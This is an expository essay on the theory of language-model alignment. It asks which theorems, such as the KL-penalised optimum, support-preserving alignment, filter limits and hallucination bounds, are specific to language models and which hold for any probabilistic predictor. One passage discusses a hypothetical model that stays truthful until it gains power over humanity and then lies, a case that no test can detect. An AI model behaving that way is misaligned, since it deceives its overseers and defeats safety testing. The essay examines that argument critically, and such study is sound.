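# Which alignment theorems are about language models, and which hold for any probabilistic predictor

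## What a theorem about a language model can assume

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes new text by drawing from those probabilities. Chatbots, coding assistants and most current AI agents run on such models. The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to do what its builders intend. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* calls a system aligned if it implements its intended objectives, and misaligned otherwise. Most work on the problem is experimental, but some consists of theorems, several of which conclude that some form of safety is impossible.

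What we can learn about language models from a theorem depends on what its proof assumes about them. Some proofs use facts about training data and prompts. Others assume only that a model takes an input and returns a partly random output, so their theorems also apply to many things besides language models.

### Maps and distributions

A stochastic map, also called a Markov kernel, assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. It can be built in any way, and its outputs don't have to be good. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.7, "fox" with 0.2 and "dog" with 0.1 is a stochastic map. It is also a noisy classifier, because its set of labels is small, and this makes it a convenient comparison for language models.

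Language models fit the definition. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a language model as a mapping from every possible prompt to a distribution over finite strings. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) calls one a parameterized kernel, which is a stochastic map with adjustable numbers (the model's weights) that determine its behaviour.

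An older definition has no prompt. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. Keeping only the strings that begin with a given prompt, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, gives a map from prompts to distributions over completions. If the strings beginning "the sky is" have total probability 0.010, and those beginning "the sky is blue" have 0.006, then "blue" follows the prompt with probability 0.6. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any distribution over text yields completions in this way for every prompt in its support (the strings to which it gives probability above zero).

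A map from prompts to answers does not determine how probable the prompts are, just as a classifier of photographs assigns no probability to the photographs. Getting a joint distribution over prompts and answers from such a map therefore requires the probabilities of the prompts as well. Only some theorems need this extra information.

### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models process text as tokens, chunks somewhere between a letter and a word. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, the name DEEPSEEK is split into D/EEP/SEE/K. Reflection AI's model Beam has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

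The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a whole text into one factor per token:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

If each of seven tokens has probability 0.45 given the ones before it, the chain rule gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.45⁷, or about 0.0037. Autoregression uses the same rule to produce text one token at a time: draw the first token, then the second given the first, and so on. The chain rule holds for every distribution over sequences, including sequences of musical notes or daily temperatures, so a proof that uses only this rule isn't specific to language models.

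Next-token probabilities do not always define a probability distribution over finite texts. Du and colleagues give an example of a model with two letters. At each step it writes "a" with probability 0.7, writes "b" with probability 0.2 or stops with probability 0.1. Once it has written "b", it never stops. Its finite strings have total probability 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third, and the other two thirds goes to infinite texts.

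### Training, and what it leaves in the model

Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for 0.5. Beam's pretraining ran over 23.8 trillion tokens. The result is a base model.

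Minimising that penalty is the same as minimising a KL divergence, as Aboulalaâ derives in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

and it is zero only when the two are equal. Take P to be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Then D(P‖Q) is 0.51 and D(Q‖P) is 0.37, so the order matters. Pretraining puts the data first. The penalty therefore becomes enormous when the model gives almost no probability to text that does occur, and stays mild when the model spares a little probability for text that never does. Truth enters nowhere in the formula. In Aboulalaâ's phrase, high probability means "typical, not correct".

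The last step of a standard language model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so the raw model can in principle write anything. Deployed systems usually set the probability of the least likely tokens to zero before sampling each token. A theorem that assumes only that harmful text has positive probability therefore applies to the raw model, but may not apply to the deployed system.

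The pretraining mixture is the pool of text, from very different kinds of sources, used to pretrain a model. Beam's mixture is 35.5% code, 35.0% English web pages, 23.9% science and mathematics and 5.0% web pages in other languages, with a small remainder. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI whose mixture is 76.1% web pages from the Common Crawl archive. Theorists use "mixture" more abstractly to mean a weighted sum of distributions, one for each kind of writer, where nobody has labelled the kinds. Suppose that careful writers produce 80% of a corpus and endorse any given rumour 10% of the time, while careless writers produce the rest and endorse it 90% of the time. A model that fits this corpus endorses a rumour with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

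If the prompt shows the writer endorsing one rumour, the writer is more likely to be careless, and the probability of endorsing the next rumour rises from 0.26 to 0.65. After two endorsements it is 0.86. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which the content of the prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In the usual demonstration, the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes the next one.

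Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3's post-training had three stages: imitating example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Post-training can change behaviour a lot, but never completely. After it, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

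### A ladder of assumptions

A proof can assume more about some of these objects than about others. The table lists six assumptions, from weakest to strongest. Each row adds one assumption to those in the rows before it.

| The theorem is about | What its proof may use | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| any stochastic map | each input has a distribution over outputs | noisy classifiers, loaded dice |
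| any computable function | some program produces the output | calculators, chess engines |
| any predictor fitted to data | the outputs resemble a training sample | spam filters, weather forecasts |
| any sequence model with one joint distribution over prompt and output | the prompt is evidence about what follows | models of DNA or of melodies |
| a model trained by gradient descent on mixed human text | the make-up of the text, the tendencies of the training method | other kinds of network trained on the same text |
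| a transformer of a given size | the architecture, its dimensions, the length of its context | only transformers of those dimensions |

(A model that draws at random still counts as a computable function if the random numbers are part of its input. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and gradient descent is the method of small repeated corrections by which developers train it.)

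A theorem about every member of a wide class also holds for every member of a narrower class inside it. For example, if a stochastic map gives a harmful output with probability p on some input, then n independent tries produce that output at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand and 5,000 tries, this comes to 99.3%. The result holds for every language model, but also for a die with a thousand faces. A safety engineer would want to know the value of p, which the theorem does not help determine. A theorem about a wide class should therefore be judged by what it adds about language models that was not already obvious for the die.

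A proof that no single method works for every member of a broad class may not hold for a narrower class, such as language models, and proofs of this kind matter for alignment. Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem shows that no single program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The question may still be decidable for a narrower class of programs. For example, a chatbot with a hard limit of 1,000 tokens per answer always stops.

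Theorems higher up use the added assumptions. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on false statements by base models. The bound is informative when the model fits its data well, and the proof needs neither token-by-token prediction nor the transformer architecture, so the bound belongs with fitted predictors. A proof needs the joint distribution when it treats the prompt as evidence about its author, as in the rumour example. The theorem that a long enough prompt can draw out bad behaviour from a mixture of good and bad text depends on treating the prompt this way.

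A close fit to the data still leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) showed in *Position*. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. When the model was given prompts that already broke the second rule, its completions still obeyed the first in 43.7% of cases. Two further models, one trained with misleading extra data and one with helpful extra data, reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but scored very differently on the rule-breaking prompts. Those prompts have probability zero in the training distribution, so the loss does not depend on how a model completes them.

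A companion result covers in-context learning. It shows that, given an idealised mixture that learns from its prompt and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some other distribution is that close to the mixture but still gets the answer wrong on a long enough prompt. In that setting, no proof can derive in-context learning from a small KL divergence alone. A proof must also use some property of the network or of how training finds its weights.

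Du and colleagues prove that a transformer's text ends with probability one, and the proof depends on the architecture. The quantities inside a transformer stay within fixed bounds however long the text grows, so the probability of stopping at each token never falls below some positive minimum. If that minimum is one in a thousand, the chance that the text continues past 10,000 tokens is under one in 20,000. Without the bounds, the conclusion can fail. Du and colleagues build a recurrent network, an older design that carries a running memory from token to token, whose finite texts have a total probability of only about 0.70. A theorem can also depend on the size of the model's context. Kalai and colleagues show that any model that sees only the last two words must be wrong at least half the time when it chooses between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely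 out of" and the same sentence with "He". That theorem doesn't apply to Beam, whose context holds a million tokens.

Few theorems are this close to real systems. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, calls current theoretical understanding "disproportionately nascent". Some of the most useful regularities it reports are curves that researchers fitted to small training runs, such as formulas that predict a model's loss from the proportions of its pretraining mixture.

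After post-training, an assistant is still a stochastic map and still a transformer, but it no longer simply fits a body of text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. On multiple-choice questions, its stated probabilities closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, but matched it less closely afterwards. A theorem that needs a close fit to data may therefore hold for the base model but not for the assistant.

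### Reading that alignment is "provably impossible"

In April 2026, PNAS Nexus published a proof that perfect alignment of AI agents is "mathematically unattainable". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) bases the proof on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's halting problem, and assumes a system expressive enough for both to apply. King's College London's announcement, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), opens by stating without qualification that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and gives the condition about sufficiently powerful systems only further down.

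The paper also reports experiments in which language models debated ethical topics. These measured how far some models could sway the opinions of others and did not test the theorem. The impossibility proof is about computable functions and uses no fact about tokens, training text or prompts, so it would apply even to an untrained system if that system were sufficiently expressive.

Because the theorem assumes nothing about architecture or training method, it still applies to new ones. For the same reason, it cannot help anyone choose between two methods. The theorem is also about guarantees, and a system that lacks a guarantee may fail one time in ten or one time in a trillion.

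*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that safety tests can never reliably show how a model will behave once it has power over humanity. It compares a function that always tells the truth with one that tells the truth until a fixed date, when the model gains that power, and lies from then on. No test before that date can distinguish the two. The logic is sound, but it applies equally to a thermostat that might reverse itself next January. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. We don't worry about the thermostat because we know enough about how thermostats work to think a reversal very unlikely. To make the argument specifically about language models, one would have to show that training on human text, or the post-training that follows, is likely to produce the second function. That would take evidence about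 trained models.

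## Finding the assumption that a proof depends on

The argument about a model that starts lying on a fixed date applied equally well to a thermostat. Swapping the model for a simpler device is a quick test of any argument, and with a proof we can do it line by line. *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (Weber and Verhoeven, 2002) discusses a similar test from Mark Steiner's 1978 account of explanatory proof. In that account, an explanatory proof relies on a property that distinguishes its object from the rest of a family, and shows that the result depends on that property. Steiner left "family" undefined, but for theorems about language models, a natural choice is the set of all stochastic maps. The noisy classifier is a convenient member of that set to substitute for the language model.

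The procedure runs as follows.

1. List every hypothesis of the theorem, including those hidden in definitions. A definition of "language model", "alignment" or "filter" often restricts what the theorem covers.
2. Replace the language model with an arbitrary stochastic map and reread the proof, with "input" for "prompt" and "output" for "completion".
3. If every line still holds, the result is generic, and you can stop.
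4. If a line fails, write down that line and the property of language models that it used.
5. Build the smallest system without any language in it that has this property, and check that the theorem holds there.

Du and colleagues prove that a transformer's text ends with probability one. Their proof shows that the probability of stopping has a positive minimum, and this step fails if an arbitrary map replaces the transformer. A light bulb with at least a one in a thousand chance of burning out each day also has such a minimum, so it eventually burns out with probability one. The transformer architecture matters to the theorem only because it supplies the minimum.

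The rumour example works the same way, with one endorsement in the prompt raising the probability of the next from 0.26 to 0.65. The calculation assumes that one hidden writer produced both the prompt and its continuation, so the result doesn't follow from a map from inputs to outputs alone. A bag of 100 coins gives the same numbers. If 80 of the coins land heads one time in ten and the other 20 land heads nine times in ten, a coin drawn at random and tossed twice has a 0.26 chance of heads on the first toss, and a 0.65 chance on the second if the first was heads.

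Both results still count as specific to language models, because their proofs fail without the property. The coin and light bulb examples show that the effect does not depend on language itself. An experimenter can then concentrate on whether real models have the property.

### Assumptions that exclude nothing

Some assumptions sound specific to language models but are true of every distribution. The most common is that the model produces text token by token. As *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) notes, the chain rule factors any language model this way. It also factors a classifier that labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.90, "fox" with 0.09 and "dog" with 0.01. We can sample the label by first drawing "cat" (probability 0.9) or "not cat", and then, after "not cat", drawing "fox" (again 0.9) or "dog". "Fox" still has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and "dog" 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but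 the classifier now produces its label in one or two tokens.

If a proof splits a text's probability into factors and later multiplies them back together, it doesn't depend on the factorization. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) distinguishes models that score whole strings from models that supply next-token probabilities. Both kinds define a distribution over strings, so a theorem about that distribution covers both.

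Any distribution over documents can be factorised into next-token probabilities, but a proof needs a further assumption if it requires those probabilities to be computed quickly. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example with documents of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where the primes are large and random. A program that can plan the whole document first can easily pick two primes, multiply them and write down all three numbers. A token-by-token model has to compute the primes from m, which is believed to be very hard. If it is, then for long enough numbers every efficient token-by-token model has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the correct distribution, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

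Conditioning on a property of the whole text raises a similar difficulty. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that even when next-token probabilities are fast to compute, finding the exact total probability of the texts that satisfy a simple constraint, such as a prescribed ending at a fixed length, can be as hard as the hardest counting problems. So conditioning a model on ending in a rhyme is a strong assumption in a proof about what an algorithm can do, though it is harmless in a proof about distributions. Token order could also matter through training, such as through the gradients from late tokens, but an argument for that would again need more than the chain rule.

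Mixtures are free in the same sense. The classifier above is a mixture of a "good" component, which never outputs "dog", and a "bad" component, which always does:

(0.90, 0.09, 0.01) = 0.99 × (0.909, 0.091, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 0, 1)

We can write any distribution as a mixture of good and bad behaviour, however we define the two, so assuming that a model is such a mixture doesn't rule out any model. The theorem that a long prompt can draw out bad behaviour needs much stronger assumptions, such as that the components stay different enough for the prompt to change their relative weights.

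### Assumptions that few systems meet

The opposite error is to dismiss a hypothesis as a technicality. An example is the assumption that the same distribution assigns a probability to the prompt and generates the output. A base model meets this assumption because pretraining fits it to whole documents, but a noisy classifier doesn't because it assigns no probability to its inputs.

The assumption is doubtful for an assistant. In the standard post-training objectives, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) write them out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, the prompts come from a fixed training distribution, and only the response affects the loss or reward. The network can still compute a probability for the words of a prompt, but these objectives don't fit that probability to anything. The prompt and the reply also come from different sources. If a user endorses the first rumour and the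 assistant judges the second, the two tosses come from different coins, and the jump from 0.26 to 0.65 no longer follows.

Another assumption of this kind is that training finds the best of all possible distributions. A well-known result about post-training depends on it, but no network of limited size can represent every distribution, and training may miss the best one that the network can represent.

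### Reward training with a KL penalty

In reward training, developers adjust a base model p₀ so that its outputs earn more of some reward r. They often add a penalty for moving away from p₀. A candidate distribution q then has the score

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − b × D(q‖p₀)

where D is the KL divergence and b, a number above zero, sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution with the highest score is

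p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an update on evidence: p₀ is the prior belief, and the exponential plays the part of the evidence.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Put the formula for p into the KL divergence of q from p and expand the logarithm:

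D(q‖p) = log Z − (1/b) Σ q(y) r(y) + D(q‖p₀) = log Z − J(q)/b

Rearranging gives J(q) = b × [log Z − D(q‖p)]. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the score is highest only when q = p. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so any output with positive probability under p₀ also has positive probability under p.

Step one of the procedure lists these hypotheses: the outputs are countable, the reward is finite and has an upper limit, b is above zero, p₀ stays fixed, and q ranges over all distributions. None of them mentions text. Korbak and colleagues set token-by-token generation aside "for simplicity" before they start. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the same formula by calculus, and begins by fixing the prompt and dropping it from the notation. That proof differentiates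 the logarithm of each probability, so it assumes that no probability is zero. Dymetman's identity doesn't need this assumption, which makes it the better proof for questions about support.

We now substitute the classifier. The bad label is "dog", which has a reward of −5. The other labels have a reward of 0, and b = 1.

| Label | Before | Reward | Before × exp(reward) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
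| cat | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90903 |
| fox | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09090 |
| dog | 0.01 | −5 | 0.000067 | 0.00007 |

The probability of the bad label falls from 1% to about 0.007%, and "cat" stays exactly ten times as probable as "fox". Every line of the proof still holds, so the result that "post-training attenuates but does not remove" applies to any probabilistic predictor at this idealised optimum.

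Complete removal is nearly optimal, though. The untrained classifier scores −0.05, a classifier that never outputs "dog" and keeps the ratio of the other two labels scores −0.01005, and the optimum is −0.00998. The penalty for removing the label is finite, but its slope grows without limit as the label's probability approaches zero, so removing the last bit of probability increases the penalty by more than it gains. If the KL divergence were reversed, to D(p₀‖q), the penalty for complete removal would be infinite. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes that order as preserving support more strongly.

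The remaining probability depends on the reward gap divided by b. At b = 0.1, the classifier would output "dog" about once in 5 × 10²³ photographs. At b = 0.05, the probability is so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero.

The proof applies to every stochastic map, but only when the map is trained this way. When b = 0, the proof can't divide by b, and its conclusion is false because every distribution that never outputs "dog" is then optimal, however it divides the probability between "cat" and "fox". Korbak and colleagues also consider a system that must never curse, and define its target by multiplying the probability of every text that contains a curse by zero. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, has an ideal optimum that gives some outputs probability zero too. Dierking and colleagues note that when each training prompt has a single target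 answer, the unconstrained optimum gives that answer probability one and everything else zero.

The KL penalty is optional. Several recipes for training reasoning models drop it, swap the order of the two distributions it compares, or change its strength over time (*SAGE*, 2026). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models such training with a checker that sometimes gives the wrong reward. In this model, the total probability of bad answers goes to zero or one without the penalty, but settles strictly between them with any positive penalty.

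### Support-preserving alignment

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, July 2026) starts from a similar idea. It calls a training method support-preserving if every answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Its first theorem assumes, roughly, that training multiplies the probability of each harmful answer by some factor above zero. The conclusion is that if harmful answers had positive total probability before training, they still do afterwards. The proof is that a sum (in the general case, an integral) of positive terms is positive.

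Dutt and colleagues state the theorem for conditional kernels (stochastic maps), so it holds for any probabilistic predictor. The hypothesis nearly contains the conclusion, and the open question is which training methods satisfy it. They count reward training and its close relatives as support-preserving as long as these avoid "hard-zero truncation". Supervised fine-tuning at its ideal optimum would not qualify.

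The paper also argues that a safety filter with a limited number of queries to the model must let some harm through. Step one shows that this claim holds only if the filter has to return one of the model's own answers or meet some other standard of usefulness, an assumption the formal statement doesn't make explicit. Without it, a filter could replace every answer with the same refusal, which would let no harm through and require no queries.

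Dutt and colleagues tested filters on several models. With the best filter, Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion parameters, had a harmful rate of 24% at one query per prompt, 12% at 16 and 9% at 64. They describe the rate as levelling off above zero, although it was still falling at the largest budget. A keyword rule decided which answers counted as harmful. The experiment also gives little evidence about support, because the first theorem would still hold if the rate were one in 10²³. Dutt and colleagues write that they do not claim alignment is impossible.

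### Whether real training reaches the optimum

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the softmax, the last step of a raw language model, keeps every probability above zero, whether or not training reaches an optimum. This holds with or without a KL penalty, and also for most image classifiers. The formula for the optimum adds a prediction of how large the probabilities will be.

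That prediction is easiest to test when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wu and colleagues show that the optimum then multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least one, so the chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts can't fall, whatever k is.

It does fall in real models. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, with its base model on 3,404 questions, allowing at least 1,024 attempts at each. ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never got right, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. On leg-counting puzzles, a version of ProRL was right 28% of the time on one attempt, and its base model 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% of the puzzles and the base model 40%.

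Some of the 175 losses may be due to sampling chance. A run of 8,192 failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success is below 0.037%. The classifier's "dog", at 0.007%, would more likely than not be absent from that many draws. The formula also assumes a fixed p₀, whereas ProRL's developers reset theirs periodically, and it describes only the prompts used in training. So the comparison shows that we can't use the formula to calculate what a real training run will do, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

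Dymetman distinguishes two reasons for such a mismatch. The network may be unable to represent the optimum, and training may fail to find the best distribution the network can represent. A toy model illustrates the first reason. It outputs one of the 27 sequences of three digits from 0 to 2, and a sequence earns a reward if its first and last digits match. The model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so the third digit cannot depend directly on the first.

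As b shrinks, the true optimum approaches the base model restricted to the nine valid sequences. Six of those, such as 010, have a different digit in the middle, and together they should keep about 49% of the probability. But the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at b = 0.2, and 99.6% on 000 alone at b = 0.01. A larger version that could represent the optimum also collapsed when b was small, which illustrates the second reason. The toy contains no language, so the failure to reach the optimum isn't specific to language models either.

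All 27 sequences kept a positive probability throughout, but a model can put 99.6% of its probability on one output without any other output reaching zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same optimum for any finite set of actions and concludes that the KL penalty prevents "mode collapse", the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few. The proof only shows that every action stays in the support, meaning its probability is never exactly zero. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines collapse as probability concentrating on fewer distinct solutions, because softmax models rarely lose an output altogether.

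Idealised optima can even give the wrong ranking of methods. Supervised fine-tuning removes alternatives at its optimum, which suggests that it should lose more solutions than reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found the opposite in training runs that were far from either optimum. They trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same data with each method and allowed 256 attempts per question. The fine-tuned model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer on four of them. On Minerva, the base model solved 63% of the questions, the fine-tuned model 67% and the reinforcement learning model 55%.

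Stopping early may matter as much as the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper on the safety of predictive systems, accepts the Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training as training converges, but adds that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its base.

The theorem also does not cover how training on one prompt affects another, since its proof handles each prompt separately. This effect is large in real networks. Dierking and colleagues trained three models, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, towards one side of cultural disagreements such as individualism against collectivism. The models came to favour that side by default, including on topics kept out of training. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt explicitly told them to answer from the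 other side. In most of these failures, the model also could not recognise which answer belonged to the other side, and further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. A theorem about this effect would have to use the fact that one set of weights handles every input, which is also true of an image classifier.

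## Recognising results that hold for any probabilistic predictor

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum holds for a three-label classifier as well as for a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on false statements by base models is almost as general. It is the best-known theorem about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements such as a wrong birthday.

### The Is-It-Valid task

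The theorem starts from a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings V and errors E. The training distribution p gives all its probability to V, so the training data contain no errors. The base model is a second distribution p̂ over the same strings, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

A lower bound on err is hard to prove because some models never make errors. One such model answers "I don't know" to everything, and another repeats random items from error-free training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore relate err to the difficulty of a classification task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must label each string "valid" or "error". Half of the strings are draws from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly from E.

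Any distribution over strings can act as such a classifier. It labels a string x "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it "error" otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of strings that it labels wrongly, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the strings above the threshold. The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately.

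- Above the threshold, the only wrongly labelled strings are errors. Each of them has probability 1/(2|E|) of coming up in the task, but more than 1/|E| under the model. The model's errors above the threshold therefore have at least twice the probability of the classifier's mistakes there.
- Below the threshold, the only wrongly labelled strings are valid ones. Twice their probability in the task equals their probability under p, and this exceeds the total that p̂ gives to everything below the threshold by at most δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest of the total is errors.

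Adding the two parts gives the inequality. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. If the classifier mislabels a quarter of the strings and δ is 0.05, the error rate is at least 0.5 − 0.003 − 0.05, or about 0.45. If δ were 0.5, the right-hand side would be negative and the bound would be vacuous.

Tokens do not appear in the proof, and Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis "does not rely on properties of next-word prediction" and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. In its abstract, the Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless attributes the initial pressure towards hallucination to next-word pretraining. Both descriptions are accurate, because developers fit today's models to text through next-word pretraining, but the proof would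 work for any other way of fitting them.

### One hundred birthdays

To see how the terms trade off, suppose there are 100 people and 365 dates, which give 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. Each valid statement has probability 0.01 under p, and the training data include 80 of them.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives all 36,500 statements the same probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
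| repeats a known birthday 80% of the time, otherwise guesses a date for one of the other 20 people | 0.1 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| as above, but guesses only 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| only repeats known birthdays | 0.1 | 0.2 | below zero | 0 |

The last three models agree on the label of every statement, so they have the same err_iiv. They differ in how often they guess. When a model guesses less, δ rises and the bound falls by the same amount.

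The example also works without a language model. If we replace the people with padlocks and the dates with codes, every number in the table stays the same. The inequality holds for any two distributions over a finite set, provided that p gives no probability to the errors, so it is a generic result.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version with prompts. In this version, the probabilities of the prompts come from outside the model, so the model only has to map each prompt to a probability distribution over answers. A noisy classifier would qualify, such as an office camera that takes an image of an employee's face and outputs one of 365 birthdays.

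For multiple-choice questions with one right answer among C options, the δ term disappears:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate that any model in the family under study can reach with any threshold. An image classifier that picks one of ten labels at random is wrong 90% of the time. Every threshold makes it judge all answers "valid" or all "error", so half of these judgments are wrong, and the bound is also 90% (2 × 0.9 × 0.5).

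### What δ measures

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. δ is a weak form of miscalibration, because it is measured at only one threshold. The first model in the table has a δ of zero although it contains no information about anyone's birthday. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing the percentage of training texts above the threshold with the percentage of texts the model generates that are above it.

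The inequality holds for every model but is informative only when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. They multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the derivative of the pretraining penalty with respect to s has magnitude δ. So if δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the penalty, and training has not yet reached a local minimum. The argument assumes that the network can at least approximate this rescaling.

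This is the only step that uses training, and it needs only the logarithmic penalty. A weather model or a spam filter trained with that penalty would also end up with a small δ, so the theorem belongs with the results about fitted predictors.

The usual evidence that base models are calibrated is the GPT-4 result on multiple-choice questions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) reprints the chart of that result with a note that the theory concerns the calibration of the statements a model generates, not of its multiple-choice answers. The chart therefore supports a small δ only indirectly.

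### Facts that appear once

The Is-It-Valid error rate is hard to observe directly, but for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern (birthdays, for example), the singleton rate of the training data provides an estimate. A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the data, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training statements. If five statements give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and two other people's birthdays appear in one statement each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

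Alan Turing devised this ratio to estimate missing mass, the probability that the next draw is something not yet in the sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on species frequencies. If a fifth of the birds in a large survey belong to species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not in the survey.

A model cannot learn a birthday that isn't in its training data, so we can treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. The model's classifier then has an expected error rate of one half on a missing person, however it treats that person. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least about the missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

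With N training statements, the full bound holds with 99% probability:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. At a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million statements and 8% for a million. For 10,000 statements the sampling correction alone is 0.90, so the bound is below zero and rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises what it has seen and guesses the rest, like the second model in the table. Its error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be made much stronger.

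Kalai and Vempala proved the original version without prompts and without "I don't know" as an answer. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post about who ate what, where, when and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. Most references to books and articles appear many times, so the bound does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The bound also does not explain errors on facts that follow rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

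Language plays no part in this argument either. *Innovation* (2026) observes that Kalai and Vempala's mathematics depends only on facts and the probability weights assigned to them. Human text affects the bound only through the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections with a few common items and a long tail of rare ones, the share of items that appear once stays constant as the collection grows. If facts on the web behave like this, more data alone will not make the bound small. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate hallucination rates if the model is calibrated well enough.

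### Why post-training and abstention escape the bound

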